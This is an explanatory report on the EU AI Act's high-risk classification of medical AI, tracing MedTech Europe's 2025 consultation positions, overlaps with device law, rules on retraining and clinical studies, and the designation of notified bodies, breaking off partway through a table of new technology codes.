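# MedTech Europe's 2025 response on classifying high-risk medical AI under the EU AI Act

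## The 2025 consultation and the test for high-risk medical AI

MedTech Europe is the trade association of Europe's medical technology industry. Its members make medical devices, diagnostic tests and digital health products. In the summer of 2025 it took part in a consultation on which AI systems count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, run by the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for artificial intelligence. High-risk systems face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban, and most AI that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients is in this category.

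The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024, though its rules take effect in stages. It is a general law that covers AI in recruitment and border control as well as medicine. Medical devices already had their own laws, two regulations that together make up device law. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR, 2017/745) governs products from plasters to pacemakers, including software with a medical purpose. The In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR, 2017/746) governs tests on samples such as blood.

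Under medical device law, a manufacturer must show through a conformity assessment that a product meets the legal requirements before putting the CE mark on it and selling it in the EU. For the simplest devices, the manufacturer carries out the assessment alone. For the rest, it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check such products. EU lawmakers tied the AI Act's high-risk category to this split, so whether the AI in a device is high-risk depends largely on whether the device needs a notified body.

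### What the AI Office asked

Article 6(5) of the Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. MedTech Europe's *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024) recommended that the Commission write the guidelines well before the end of the transition period, with active input from stakeholders.

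The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 to collect practical examples and points that needed clarifying. In *The European Commission stakeholder consultation on high-risk AI systems* (2025), the law firm CMS described it as of particular interest to health companies. In *EU Commission Consultation on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), the law firm Greenberg Traurig listed practical problems these companies could raise: overlap with the MDR, the burden of conformity assessments, and the availability of notified bodies.

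Some respondents published their replies, which reproduce the questionnaire. One example is *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) by AIOTI, an alliance that promotes AI and connected devices. The questionnaire had five sections. Section 1 covered AI in products that already have EU safety laws, including medical devices. Section 2 covered uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, across eight areas such as employment and law enforcement. Section 3 covered general points, such as how to establish a system's intended purpose. Section 4 covered the duties that follow from the high-risk label, and Section 5 covered whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices needed changing.

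The six questions in Section 1 covered twenty product laws, and none was about medical devices alone. The AI Office asked whether respondents supplied or used AI under these laws (Question 1) and which of several types of component met the Act's definition of a "safety component" (Question 2). Questions 3 to 5 were for examples of AI that performs a safety function in a product, AI that performs none but could endanger people if it failed, and AI that is itself the product. For each example, respondents picked the relevant law from a list, which for a device maker would be the MDR or the IVDR. They had 750 characters to describe the example and 500 to say what was unclear. Question 6 allowed 3,000 characters for anything else. Complaints about overlap with device law belonged mostly in Section 4, where respondents could point to specific provisions of other EU laws.

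No public copy of MedTech Europe's response has been found. The association's web page listing its AI papers, *AI*, does not include it, and the AI Office promised only a summary of aggregated results that would not quote respondents directly. The closest available record is two MedTech Europe documents from the following weeks, the press release *One year of AI Act* (1 August 2025) and the position paper *The medical technology industry's views on simplification of EU digital legislation* (20 August 2025). The association may or may not have made the same arguments in its response.

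In the press release of 1 August it warned that manufacturers risked being caught between "overlapping legal requirements, unclear definitions, and regulatory bottlenecks", without naming the definitions. The position paper of 20 August is more specific. It makes six requests about the AI Act:

- a later start date
- a clear route for notified bodies to qualify
- an exemption for clinical testing before sale
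- consistent terms for changes to a device after sale
- no duplicate risk management
- international standards in preference to EU-only ones

None of the six is about which devices should count as high-risk. By then, at least in public, the association was arguing mostly about what that classification entails.

The Commission missed its February deadline. Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that a draft and a second consultation came out on 19 May 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes the chapter on regulated products. According to the second consultation's form, which the software industry group BSA reproduced in its reply, the draft takes account of the 2025 answers and input from the member states. That consultation closed on 23 July 2026.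 No final version had appeared by early December, and no reply from MedTech Europe to the second consultation has been found.

### From device class to high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which include the MDR and the IVDR, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment before sale, which for a medical device is done by a notified body. The European Commission notes that AI supplied outside a machine, as a software update, an add-on or a remote service, can also qualify.

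A manufacturer first has to establish whether its product is a medical device, which depends on the purpose it gives the product. Software that books hospital appointments has no medical purpose, so device law does not apply and Article 6(1) does not cover it through this route. Stand-alone software with a medical purpose is itself the device, so its maker does not need to apply the definition of a safety component and only has to determine the device's class.

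MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) & In vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR)* (2025), a question-and-answer guide also known as MDCG 2025-6, has a table that runs through the classes. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) brings together representatives of all member states. It endorsed the guide in June 2025 jointly with the AI Board, its counterpart under the AI Act. The guide binds nobody and does not express the Commission's official position. For the ordinary classes the result is this:

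| Device class | Notified body needed? | High-risk, if the AI is the device or its safety component? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I (except sterile, measuring and reusable surgical devices) | No | No |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A (non-sterile) | No | No |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |

The exceptions in class I need a notified body only for the aspect in question, such as sterility. They matter little for stand-alone software, which cannot be sterile or a surgical instrument, though it can in principle have a measuring function.

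Software that reads chest scans and marks suspected tumours for a radiologist, for example, is a medical device because it has a medical purpose and is sold in its own right. Rule 11, the MDR's classification rule for software, puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A missed tumour might lead to any of these outcomes, so a manufacturer and its notified body could disagree about the right class. The software is high-risk under the AI Act whichever class they choose, because all three require a notified body. It is high-risk even though a radiologist makes the final decision, because Rule 11 applies to information that feeds into that decision.

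Rule 11 places diagnostic, therapeutic and monitoring software in higher classes and leaves all other software in Class I. A standard Class I example is an app that predicts ovulation from temperature readings for a couple trying to conceive. Its manufacturer does the conformity assessment alone, so Article 6(1) does not make the app high-risk, even if it uses machine learning to make the predictions. Very little software that a hospital would buy for clinical decisions qualifies for Class I.

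An AI system in a low device class can still be high-risk, because Article 6(2) classifies systems as high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* highlights the Commission's point that emergency triage systems may also be medical devices. Those that are devices are subject to requirements under both the MDR and the AI Act, according to the law firm summary in Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. A class I triage tool would therefore still be high-risk unless one of the Act's narrow exemptions for Annex III uses applied.

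The European Commission also holds that manufacturers cannot keep their AI out of the high-risk category by choosing "internal control", meaning their own checks, over third-party assessment. Some product laws allow this choice if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a product a presumption of legal compliance. In the Commission's view, the choice gives manufacturers flexibility in proving compliance but does not affect the risk classification. It treats internal control under mandatory harmonised standards as equivalent to third-party assessment when classifying the AI.

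Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this reading expansive and expects it to make substantially more AI systems high-risk. The Commission's examples are toys, machinery and radio equipment. The reading affects device makers less, because device law offers no such opt-out from class IIa upwards. Ordinary class I devices go through internal control, but their makers don't have to apply harmonised standards, so the Commission's reasoning should not cover them.

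### Two scales of risk

MedTech Europe objected to the arrangement while the AI Act was still a proposal. Its *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules* (2022) criticised the "diverging classification systems" in the two bodies of law. The MDR sorts devices into four main classes, while the AI Act draws a single line near the bottom of that scale, between class I and class IIa. Software that the MDR treats as a moderate risk therefore gets the same label as software whose errors could kill.

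In its draft, the European Commission responds by citing Recital 51 of the AI Act. The Commission reads the Act as leaving each product's risk profile unchanged and building on the classes already assigned under sectoral law. This is a good reply to a charge of contradiction, because nobody has to assess a device's class twice and nothing in the Act can move a device from class IIa to class IIb.

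This reply is weaker if the complaint is about proportion. The Commission also writes that only AI systems with significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights are high-risk. But for stand-alone medical software, the only test of that risk is whether device law requires a notified body, and it requires one for software well below the highest risk class. How much this matters depends on how heavy the extra duties are in practice and how much they repeat existing device law.

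### The dispute over "safety component"

AI inside a larger machine raises a different problem. A CT scanner is a class IIb device and always needs a notified body. If AI in the scanner is not itself a device, its high-risk status depends entirely on whether it is a safety component.

Article 3(14) of the original Act defined a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. AIOTI told the AI Office in 2025 that the definition was unclear. Device manufacturers have also struggled with the term, and with first deciding whether the device is the AI system or merely contains one.

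The European Commission reads the definition of a safety component as two separate grounds, and an AI system that meets either one qualifies. The first is that the AI has a "safety function", meaning that the provider, here the manufacturer, intends it to prevent or reduce a risk to people or property. Evidence of that intent comes from the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales material. The second ground concerns the consequences if the AI fails, whatever the manufacturer intended, and the evidence for it is the system's architecture and the ways in which it can fail.

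Much of this follows the 2025 questionnaire. The draft's examples of safety functions, such as detecting dangerous situations, preventing harm or supervising another safety system, are almost the same as the component types the AI Office listed in Question 2. That list also included optimising a product's performance, which the draft gives as an example of a function that is not in itself a safety function. The draft leaves out one option, components critical to a product's core functionality, whether or not they relate to safety. The AI Office seems to have worked out much of its interpretation before the consultation.

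The draft gives examples from lifts, trains, farm equipment and toys, but none from medicine. The most relevant example for a device maker is probably a household gas appliance. AI that tunes the burner for efficiency has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that only plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill.

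In the scanner, AI that adjusts the radiation dose to get a sharper image would be a safety component if a fault could overexpose the patient. A feature that remembers each technician's preferred screen layout would not be. Cases between these two are harder to classify, but the Commission's wording tends to include them. The Commission counts false negatives and false positives as malfunctions, and temporary impairment and serious psychological trauma as harm to health. A merely theoretical possibility of failure, inconvenience or purely financial loss is not enough. Even so, a good deal of the AI in a device that a patient depends on could meet this standard.

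The Commission disagreed with AIOTI, which had asked it to keep cybersecurity and safety apart. The alliance cited a recital under which components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components. The Commission limits that exclusion to critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. In other settings, AI that protects a product from intruders can be a safety component if its failure would endanger people. AI that guards an insulin pump against tampering would be an obvious candidate.

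Lawmakers have since rewritten the definition in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment of the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products. In a recital to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they state that the old wording was not clear enough and could stretch the high-risk category further than the risks justify. A safety function now has to be the AI's intended purpose, and functions that serve solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not count.

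The critics were right about the clarity, but the change in scope is modest. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) points out that AI whose failure or malfunction could endanger health and safety is still a safety component, so the classification of the scanner's dose-adjusting AI does not change. The Commission will have to update its draft, which quotes the old definition, but it may not have to rewrite much because the draft's account of a safety function already closely matches the lawmakers' recital.

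Steptoe also reports a clarification that high-risk AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor if the relevant product law allows the manufacturer to rely on harmonised standards without one. A toy containing high-risk AI could therefore still go through internal control. A class IIa device would still need a notified body because device law requires one.

### What the doctors answered

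The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations with more than 1.7 million doctors in 37 countries, raised quite different concerns in its reply to the same 2025 questionnaire. Its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) reached the AI Office on the last evening of the consultation. CPME skipped the section on devices and safety components and answered five questions, all from Sections 4 and 5. This doesn't mean it approved of the device test, but it was evidently more concerned with what happens once an AI system is in use.

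The chief one is liability. CPME argued that doctors who use an AI system in line with their training and the instructions should have full indemnity against adverse outcomes. Otherwise, it warned, they would lose the incentive to use new systems. It wanted new legislation on self-learning algorithms to settle who is responsible for what. MedTech Europe's August 2025 papers also complained of legal uncertainty, but mostly asked for fewer overlapping rules and more time.

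Some of CPME's other answers only loosely address the questions. When asked about the template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, it raised misdiagnosis, underdiagnosis, and insurers' use of AI to refuse cover or raise premiums. It answered a question about how that assessment should fit with data protection law by calling for medical regulators to have access to the algorithm when someone complains, while respecting trade secrets. It wanted a provision to that effect reinstated.

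Only one of CPME's answers addressed classification. When the AI Office asked which uses it should add to Annex III, CPME named emotion recognition, including systems meant to detect alcohol addiction or violent behaviour, and argued that nobody should deploy them without clear validation. CPME also wanted guidelines on contracts between suppliers and users, because the supplier may know far more than the buyer, and asked that they cover adequate training before a system is used in healthcare.

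## Requirements that the AI Act and device law both impose

Once the AI in a medical device counts as high-risk, the manufacturer has to comply with both device law and the AI Act. In its position paper of 20 August 2025, MedTech Europe argued that device law already covers the safety and performance of these products, and that overlapping rules cause delay and legal uncertainty. Its main examples of overlap were risk management, changes to a device after sale, and clinical testing before sale.

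MedTech Europe had already raised all of these complaints in its position of 13 March 2024, written in response to the European Parliament's vote on the Act. It also wanted the Commission to confirm that one set of technical documentation would be enough for both laws. The 2025 list omits that request, probably because it was no longer needed. Article 11(2) of the Act provides for a single set, as the MDCG confirmed in its guide MDCG 2025-6.

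The guide is the closest thing to an official reply to the association's other complaints. It came out on 19 June 2025, according to the European Commission's short news announcement, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). Device makers therefore had about a month to read it before the consultation closed.

### Risk management and technical standards

Device law requires a manufacturer to identify how a device could cause harm, reduce those risks, and keep checking for new ones for as long as the device is in use. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires a risk management system, and MDCG describes the process under both laws as continuous and iterative. Article 9 mostly adds to the risks the manufacturer must look for, which include risks to fundamental rights, biases in the data and weaknesses in the system's robustness. The manufacturer must also test the AI against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

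Suppose a program for detecting skin cancer misses more melanomas on dark skin than on light skin. Under device law, the missed melanomas are a risk to patients. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer must also consider whether the unequal error rate amounts to discrimination and whether the training data caused it. The same engineers would probably use much the same tests for both laws.

MedTech Europe warned that duplicate requirements would make compliance more complex, especially for small companies, and could lead to fragmented audits or slower approvals. Article 8(2) of the AI Act addresses part of this concern by letting manufacturers build the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures they already have under device law. Article 9(10) does the same for risk management. Manufacturers therefore don't need a second set of files or a second risk management department,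 and MDCG "strongly" encourages them to use this flexibility.

The association also asked the Commission to confirm that compliance with the device sector's risk standards can fulfil the AI Act's obligations. Article 8(2) does not provide for this, and MDCG stresses that manufacturers who use the article to combine procedures must still comply fully with both laws. The maker of the skin-cancer program can keep all its analysis in one file, but that analysis must cover discrimination even though the device standard doesn't require it.

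The association also worried that the AI standards might conflict with those for devices. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, are writing general AI standards, including one on risk management, while device makers already follow a risk management standard of their own. If the two were incompatible, a manufacturer that followed one could lose the presumption of compliance that comes with the other. MedTech Europe gave no example of an actual conflict, which would have been difficult in August 2025 because the AI standards were not finished. Article 40 of the Act already required the Commission to request standards consistent with those of each sector. The association had welcomed that requirement in 2024, but it feared that the drafters would not achieve this consistency.

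In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council required the Commission to ask the standards bodies, without undue delay, for standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together. This is close to the coordination that MedTech Europe wanted, but it may come late. According to the recitals, the joint standards should build on harmonised standards already published under each law, and the AI standards have been delayed, which lawmakers gave as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The new provision also does not favour international standards over EU-only ones. The association has asked for that preference since 2024, arguing that separate European standards mean extra work for companies that sell worldwide.

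### Retraining an algorithm after sale

MedTech Europe has a better case on changes to a device. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Device law and its guidance use "substantial change" and "significant change" to decide when a notified body must approve a change or carry out a new assessment. Neither law makes these similar-sounding terms equivalent.

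A manufacturer might sell software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans, then retrain it on newer scans a year after the first sale. The legal result of the retraining depends largely on what the manufacturer documented before that first sale.

If the manufacturer planned the retraining, it can describe the plan in the technical documentation, and the notified body checks the plan during the original assessment. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes that follow such a plan are not a substantial modification. MDCG expects the plan to specify clearly the changes, the initial performance and how the manufacturer will validate later changes. It also concludes that a planned change is not a change to the certified device under the MDR or IVDR, so one plan should work for both the AI Act and device law.

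Article 43(4) refers to systems that "continue to learn" after sale, which arguably does not cover software that a company retrains in-house and ships as a new version. This probably makes no difference, because the definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

If the company did not plan the retraining, it has to work out whether the new version affects compliance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a think tank on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft, says retraining might affect compliance if, for example, it alters accuracy across subgroups. A version that finds more tumours overall but misses more in women could therefore need a new assessment. Retraining the software to detect heart disease as well changes its intended purpose, which makes the modification substantial however accurate the new version is.

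MedTech Europe feared "redundant conformity assessments for routine software updates". This fear seems overstated for a company that plans its updates. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which manufacturers who need a new assessment do not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unchanged. The Blue Guide also allows companies to treat software updates as maintenance if the updates do not affect compliance.

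The association's other fear, that notified bodies and national authorities would interpret the terms differently, is harder to dismiss. MDCG included a question about alignment in the guide but did not really answer it. It called substantial modification an "autonomous concept" of the AI Act, pointed to guidelines that the Commission had yet to write, and said that someone would then have to assess how they apply to devices. Until then, two notified bodies could disagree about whether the same unplanned retraining is a substantial modification.

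MedTech Europe asked for a definition aligned with device law, clear treatment of self-learning algorithms, and joint guidance, perhaps in a revised MDCG 2025-6. CERRE also recommends listing changes that do and do not qualify, and suggests drawing on MDCG's existing guidance on software changes, which includes worked examples and a flowchart. That guidance would need adapting because MDCG wrote it for devices with certificates from before the MDR. The Omnibus did not change the AI Act's definition, and in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines.

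Under the amended Article 111(2), a device that reaches the market before 2 August 2028 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design undergoes "significant changes". The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that a company that has lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling the same type and model. MDCG had read the original law more strictly, counting each unit separately, so units sold after the start date would have had to comply even if their design predated it.

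This concession helps manufacturers, but it could discourage them from improving older products. If the chest-scan company retrained its software in 2029, the change might count as significant and trigger all the high-risk duties at once. The company could not rely on a plan approved under Article 43(4) if the software had never been through an AI Act assessment. It might therefore see keeping the old algorithm as commercially safer, even if a retrained one would find more tumours.

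CERRE also describes a case in which the rule on planned changes may catch too few changes. A hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses that score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The supplier recalibrates the scoring system under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems now receive scores outside the range on which their makers validated them, and the ward alarms may get worse although nobody has changed them. The update is probably not a substantial modification, because the test applies to each system separately.

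### Clinical studies before the CE mark

Manufacturers of higher-risk devices need clinical evidence to obtain the CE mark. They often have to collect it by testing the device in real conditions, in a "clinical investigation" under the MDR or a "performance study" under the IVDR. MedTech Europe explained in 2024 that a device in such a study needs no CE mark and does not count as "placed on the market" or "put into service" under EU product law.

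The AI Act has no explicit exemption for these studies. It defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for first use for its intended purpose, either directly to the deployer (the organisation that uses it) or for the provider's own use. A hospital trial of tumour-detection software on patients comes close to meeting this definition. If the definition did apply, the manufacturer would need a CE mark under the AI Act before running the study that produces the evidence for a CE mark under device law.

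Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before an AI system reaches the market or enters service. But CERRE points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MDCG classifies clinical investigations and performance studies as real-world testing. MDCG concluded that these studies can still go ahead if they comply with device law, because Article 60 permits real-world testing before sale and leaves the existing rules on testing medical devices intact.

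That is surely the sensible reading, as lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted to block the studies that device approval depends on. But its legal basis was thin, because in 2025 the permission in Article 60 covered only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and most medical AI is high-risk under Annex I. MDCG was relying on a clause about devices in an article that otherwise did not apply to most medical AI.

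Non-binding guidance did not satisfy MedTech Europe because a company about to start a long study would risk a national authority reading the Act differently from the guidance, and only the Court of Justice could settle the matter. The association asked for an explicit exemption for devices in these studies, provided the studies comply with device law and respect fundamental rights.

The European Parliament and Council have since given MedTech Europe part of what it wanted. The Omnibus extends Article 60 to products under Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices, and allows manufacturers to test them in real-world conditions "at any time before" they are placed on the market or put into service. Now that this wording is binding law, it is hard to argue that a study in itself puts a device into service.

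The change still allows testing only under certain conditions, such as having a real-world testing plan. The lawmakers add that it is "without prejudice" to other EU law on testing these products. A manufacturer could take this to mean that a study approved under device law has no further requirements to meet, while a cautious authority might want it to meet the Article 60 conditions as well.

### What the AI Act adds

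MedTech Europe's general claim is that the two laws cover much of the same ground. MDCG describes them as complementary, because device law deals with the risks of medical software but does not "explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". Its comparison of the requirements comes down to roughly this:

| Subject | Device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Full system required | AI-specific elements, which can go into the existing system |
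| Technical documentation | Software design, data processing and risk management | Data governance and AI performance testing, in the same file |
| Monitoring after sale | Required | Interaction with other AI systems; monitoring by deployers |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Protection against AI-specific attacks, such as poisoned training data |
| Data | Robust clinical data that represent the intended patients | Rules for training, validation and testing data, with checks for bias |
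| Information for users | Purpose, operation and limitations | Enough explanation to interpret the AI's outputs |
| Human oversight | General rules on safe design and use | Built-in means for people to oversee the system and intervene |
| Records | Tracing each device through the supply chain | Automatic logs of what the system does |
| Fundamental rights | Informed consent in clinical studies | Risk assessment and validation that cover rights such as non-discrimination |

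MedTech Europe is largely right that manufacturers already do most of what the AI Act requires for quality management, documentation and monitoring. Device law has no close counterpart to the Act's requirements for automatic logs and explicit human oversight, or to its detailed rules for training data. Manufacturers may well do some of these things already, because an AI system trained on poor data could fail device law's general safety and performance requirements. But the AI Act specifies how to do them, which device law mostly leaves to the manufacturer.

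MedTech Europe has raised little objection to these additions. In March 2024 it praised the final text's provisions on data governance and human oversight, and none of its August 2025 requests would remove the duties on data, oversight or logs for devices on sale.

MDCG gives one example of tension between the two laws, which concerns human oversight. Under the AI Act, people must be able to intervene in what a high-risk system does. But stopping the software of a highly autonomous surgical device at a critical moment could endanger the patient, so MDCG advises against allowing intervention at such points. The manufacturer has to resolve this in its risk assessment. This is closer to a substantive conflict than the risk management overlap that MedTech Europe described, and combining paperwork would not resolve it.

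The European Parliament and Council are not entirely consistent on whether the AI Act overlaps with product law. In one recital to the Omnibus, they state that the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. But they also added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit certain AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. That power would have little purpose if the laws never overlapped.

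Article 2(13) could give MedTech Europe the substitution it sought on risk management. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027 and may not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. Based on MDCG's account, parts of quality management look like plausible candidates for relief, but automatic logs do not. Separate guidelines, due by 1 August 2027, will cover combining procedures under Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3), the last of which concerns quality management. Parliament or the Council can block the Article 2(13) rules within three months, or six if either extends the period. If the Commission adopted the rules at the deadline and the period were extended, manufacturers might not know which duties they could drop until February 2028, six months before the high-risk requirements start to apply.

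## Who may assess AI in medical devices

In 2025 it was unclear which notified bodies could check medical devices against the AI Act as well as device law. MedTech Europe feared there would be too few, and wanted the bodies that already certify medical devices to check them against the AI requirements too, without first going through a long new approval process.

### One assessment under two laws

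The basic rule in Article 43(3) of the AI Act is that the manufacturer follows the conformity assessment procedure in the MDR or IVDR, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The maker of the chest-scan software therefore does not need a second procedure for the AI.

Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper by the association of notified bodies for medical devices, lists several extra powers that notified bodies get. A notified body may examine the data the manufacturer used to train and test the AI, and may run its own tests if the documentation does not clearly show compliance. Team-NB expected practical difficulties with both, because access to patient data has to comply with data protection law and independent tests need good data from a source other than the manufacturer.

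A device-law body may assess AI only if it meets certain conditions, which Article 43(3) takes from Article 31. It must be independent of the companies it assesses and have enough competent staff who understand AI, data and the Act's requirements. The national authority must have checked these points when it approved the body under device law. But most of the original approvals are older than the AI Act, so they cannot have included a check against Article 31. According to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission funded, 50 bodies were already approved under device law in July 2024, a month before the Act entered into force.

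A body can also apply for designation under the AI Act itself. Article 29(4) lets it support that application with documents and certificates from its earlier designations. This saves paperwork, but the body still has to go through the procedure.

Doctors' and hospital groups saw less of a problem. In their *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (2026), the doctors' committee CPME and the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation (HOPE) argued that the same notified bodies would handle both devices and high-risk AI. They also thought the AI Act would make the bodies' work more consistent by specifying what to assess, such as dataset quality and the design of human oversight. Without the Act, they warned, the capacity to certify AI devices would depend on each body's choices.

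MedTech Europe is right that the AI Act allows one body to assess both a medical device and the AI in it. However, its 2025 response bases this on Article 8(2), which is about combining procedures, and does not discuss the conditions a body must meet under Article 43(3). The argument therefore doesn't show that enough bodies will qualify in time.

### Full designation or technology codes

MedTech Europe first raised the issue in December 2022, when the Act was still a draft. Its *Reaction to the EU Council's General Approach on the AI Act* asked that notified bodies under device law be eligible to assess AI too, if they had the right resources and expertise. Otherwise, MedTech Europe warned, manufacturers might face two parallel assessments, one for the AI and one for the rest of the device. It also worried that draft Article 43(3) would require notified bodies to undergo a second review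 of their competence. The final Act removed the risk of parallel assessments, but not the risk of a second review.

By 2025 the argument was about how notified bodies designated under medical device law would prove their competence in AI. Team-NB described two routes. A body could seek full designation under the AI Act, which Team-NB expected to take considerable time, or its existing designation could be extended through technology codes. These codes state which kinds of device or technology a notified body is competent to assess. The device-law list already includes codes for software, and authorities could add the AI Act's requirements to what those codes cover.

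Team-NB strongly preferred extending the codes, which it called "a fast and easy route". It had noticed "with increasing concern" that this route had been ruled out in some recent discussions. It considered that exclusion contrary to Article 43(3). Both routes also depended on national laws that some member states had not yet passed.

The German industry association BVMed came to a similar conclusion in *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from October. BVMed counted 51 notified bodies under the MDR, almost all of which held the codes for software (MDA 0315) and for devices that incorporate software (MDS 1009). It argued that a full new procedure might make sense in sectors with no outside assessment until now, but not for medical devices. It wanted authorities to designate experienced bodies "pragmatically" on the basis of Article 29(4).

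BVMed's legal argument is weaker than Team-NB's, because Article 29(4) helps only bodies that are already applying for AI Act designation. Its argument about experience is also questionable, since having a software code does not prove that a body has done much work on AI. Team-NB (2025) reported in June that its members had issued 127 MDR certificates and two IVDR certificates for AI or machine-learning devices by the end of 2024, about 1% of all the certificates they had issued under the two regulations. One certificate can cover several devices, so the true share of AI devices may be higher, but many of the smaller bodies have probably assessed few or none. The two IVDR certificates suggest that experience with AI in diagnostic tests is especially limited.

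MedTech Europe made two different requests about codes in August 2025. In its press release of 1 August, it asked the Commission to confirm that existing device-law bodies could assess AI, and to introduce "AI-specific technology codes". In its position paper of 20 August, it asked instead for the use of the existing MDR and IVDR codes, and for guidelines confirming that "appropriately scoped" bodies could assess AI under the existing device procedures.

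The requests are compatible if the association meant that authorities should rely on the existing codes and add a few for AI to the same list. A notified body would then keep its designation under device law and only widen its scope. But the August 20 paper refers to existing codes for bodies "designated under the AI Act", which implies that they would need a new designation anyway. The association did not explain the change. It probably cared more about sparing notified bodies a long procedure than about which codes the authorities used.

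### Is there a shortage of notified bodies?

In the August 20 paper, MedTech Europe cited reports of a "proportionally low number" of notified bodies planning to seek AI Act designation, but gave no figure. It also pointed out that lawmakers had extended the deadlines in device law four times, in its view largely because designation was slow or had not happened.

The early figures support this account of device law. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows only 18 designated bodies under the MDR in 2020, and four under the IVDR. Manufacturers also contributed to the delays by submitting incomplete applications. About 75% of the files that Team-NB's members received in 2024 lacked at least half of the required information, and about 65% still did in 2025.

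The number of bodies has since grown a lot. The Austrian National Public Health Institute counted 53 in March 2026, of which 34 could assess devices only under the MDR, one only under the IVDR, and 18 under both. Makers of diagnostic tests therefore still have far fewer bodies to choose from than makers of other medical devices, 19 compared with 52.

Notified bodies also appear better staffed than MedTech Europe's warning implies. In June 2025 Team-NB announced that they had "more than sufficient resources to meet market needs". Some of their experts were short of work because manufacturers had suspended applications or were slow to answer questions. In 2025 the bodies cut their in-house assessment staff by 8% and their contractors by 21%, the first fall in more than ten years. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* attributes the cuts to a reduced workload.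 After the cuts, the bodies still had more in-house assessors than in 2023.

Certification has been slow despite spare staff. In Team-NB's 2025 survey, the most common time to obtain a new certificate was 13 to 18 months under both regulations. The averages may also hide queues at particular bodies. Alexey Shiryaev of DNV, a notified body headquartered in Norway, told Medical Device Network in 2026 that capacity was "already stretched" under device law.

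Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation at the Dresden University of Technology, told Medical Device Network that the delay came more from the process of designating notified bodies for AI than from a shortage of them or their lack of readiness. His explanation fits the figures best. Europe has plenty of bodies that can assess medical devices, but that does not help a manufacturer if they lack the legal power to assess the AI.

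It also explains why Team-NB could report ample resources in June and warn of a shortage four months later. In its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025), Team-NB told the Commission that a lack of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the AI Act, and asked to reuse the existing designation frameworks. It complained that overly detailed qualification requirements were raising the bodies' costs, and wanted rules on billing manufacturers for extra work, such as repeating tests or dealing with incomplete files. Team-NB's members would benefit commercially from lighter approval and fuller payment, but its concern about slow designation matches the view of Gilbert, who does not speak for the notified bodies.

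### The codes and deadlines adopted in 2026

Lawmakers chose to require both designation and codes. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) requires bodies that assess devices under medical device law to apply for designation under the AI Act if they want to assess high-risk AI. New codes define what each designation covers.

The codes are in a new Annex XIV. One set identifies the product law, with AIP 0111 for the MDR and AIP 0112 for the IVDR. Another set, beginning with AIH, identifies the type of AI. For some typical products, the combinations would probably be:

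| Product | Product code | AI technology code |
|---|---|---|
| Software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans | AIP 0111 | AIH 0204 (images and video) |
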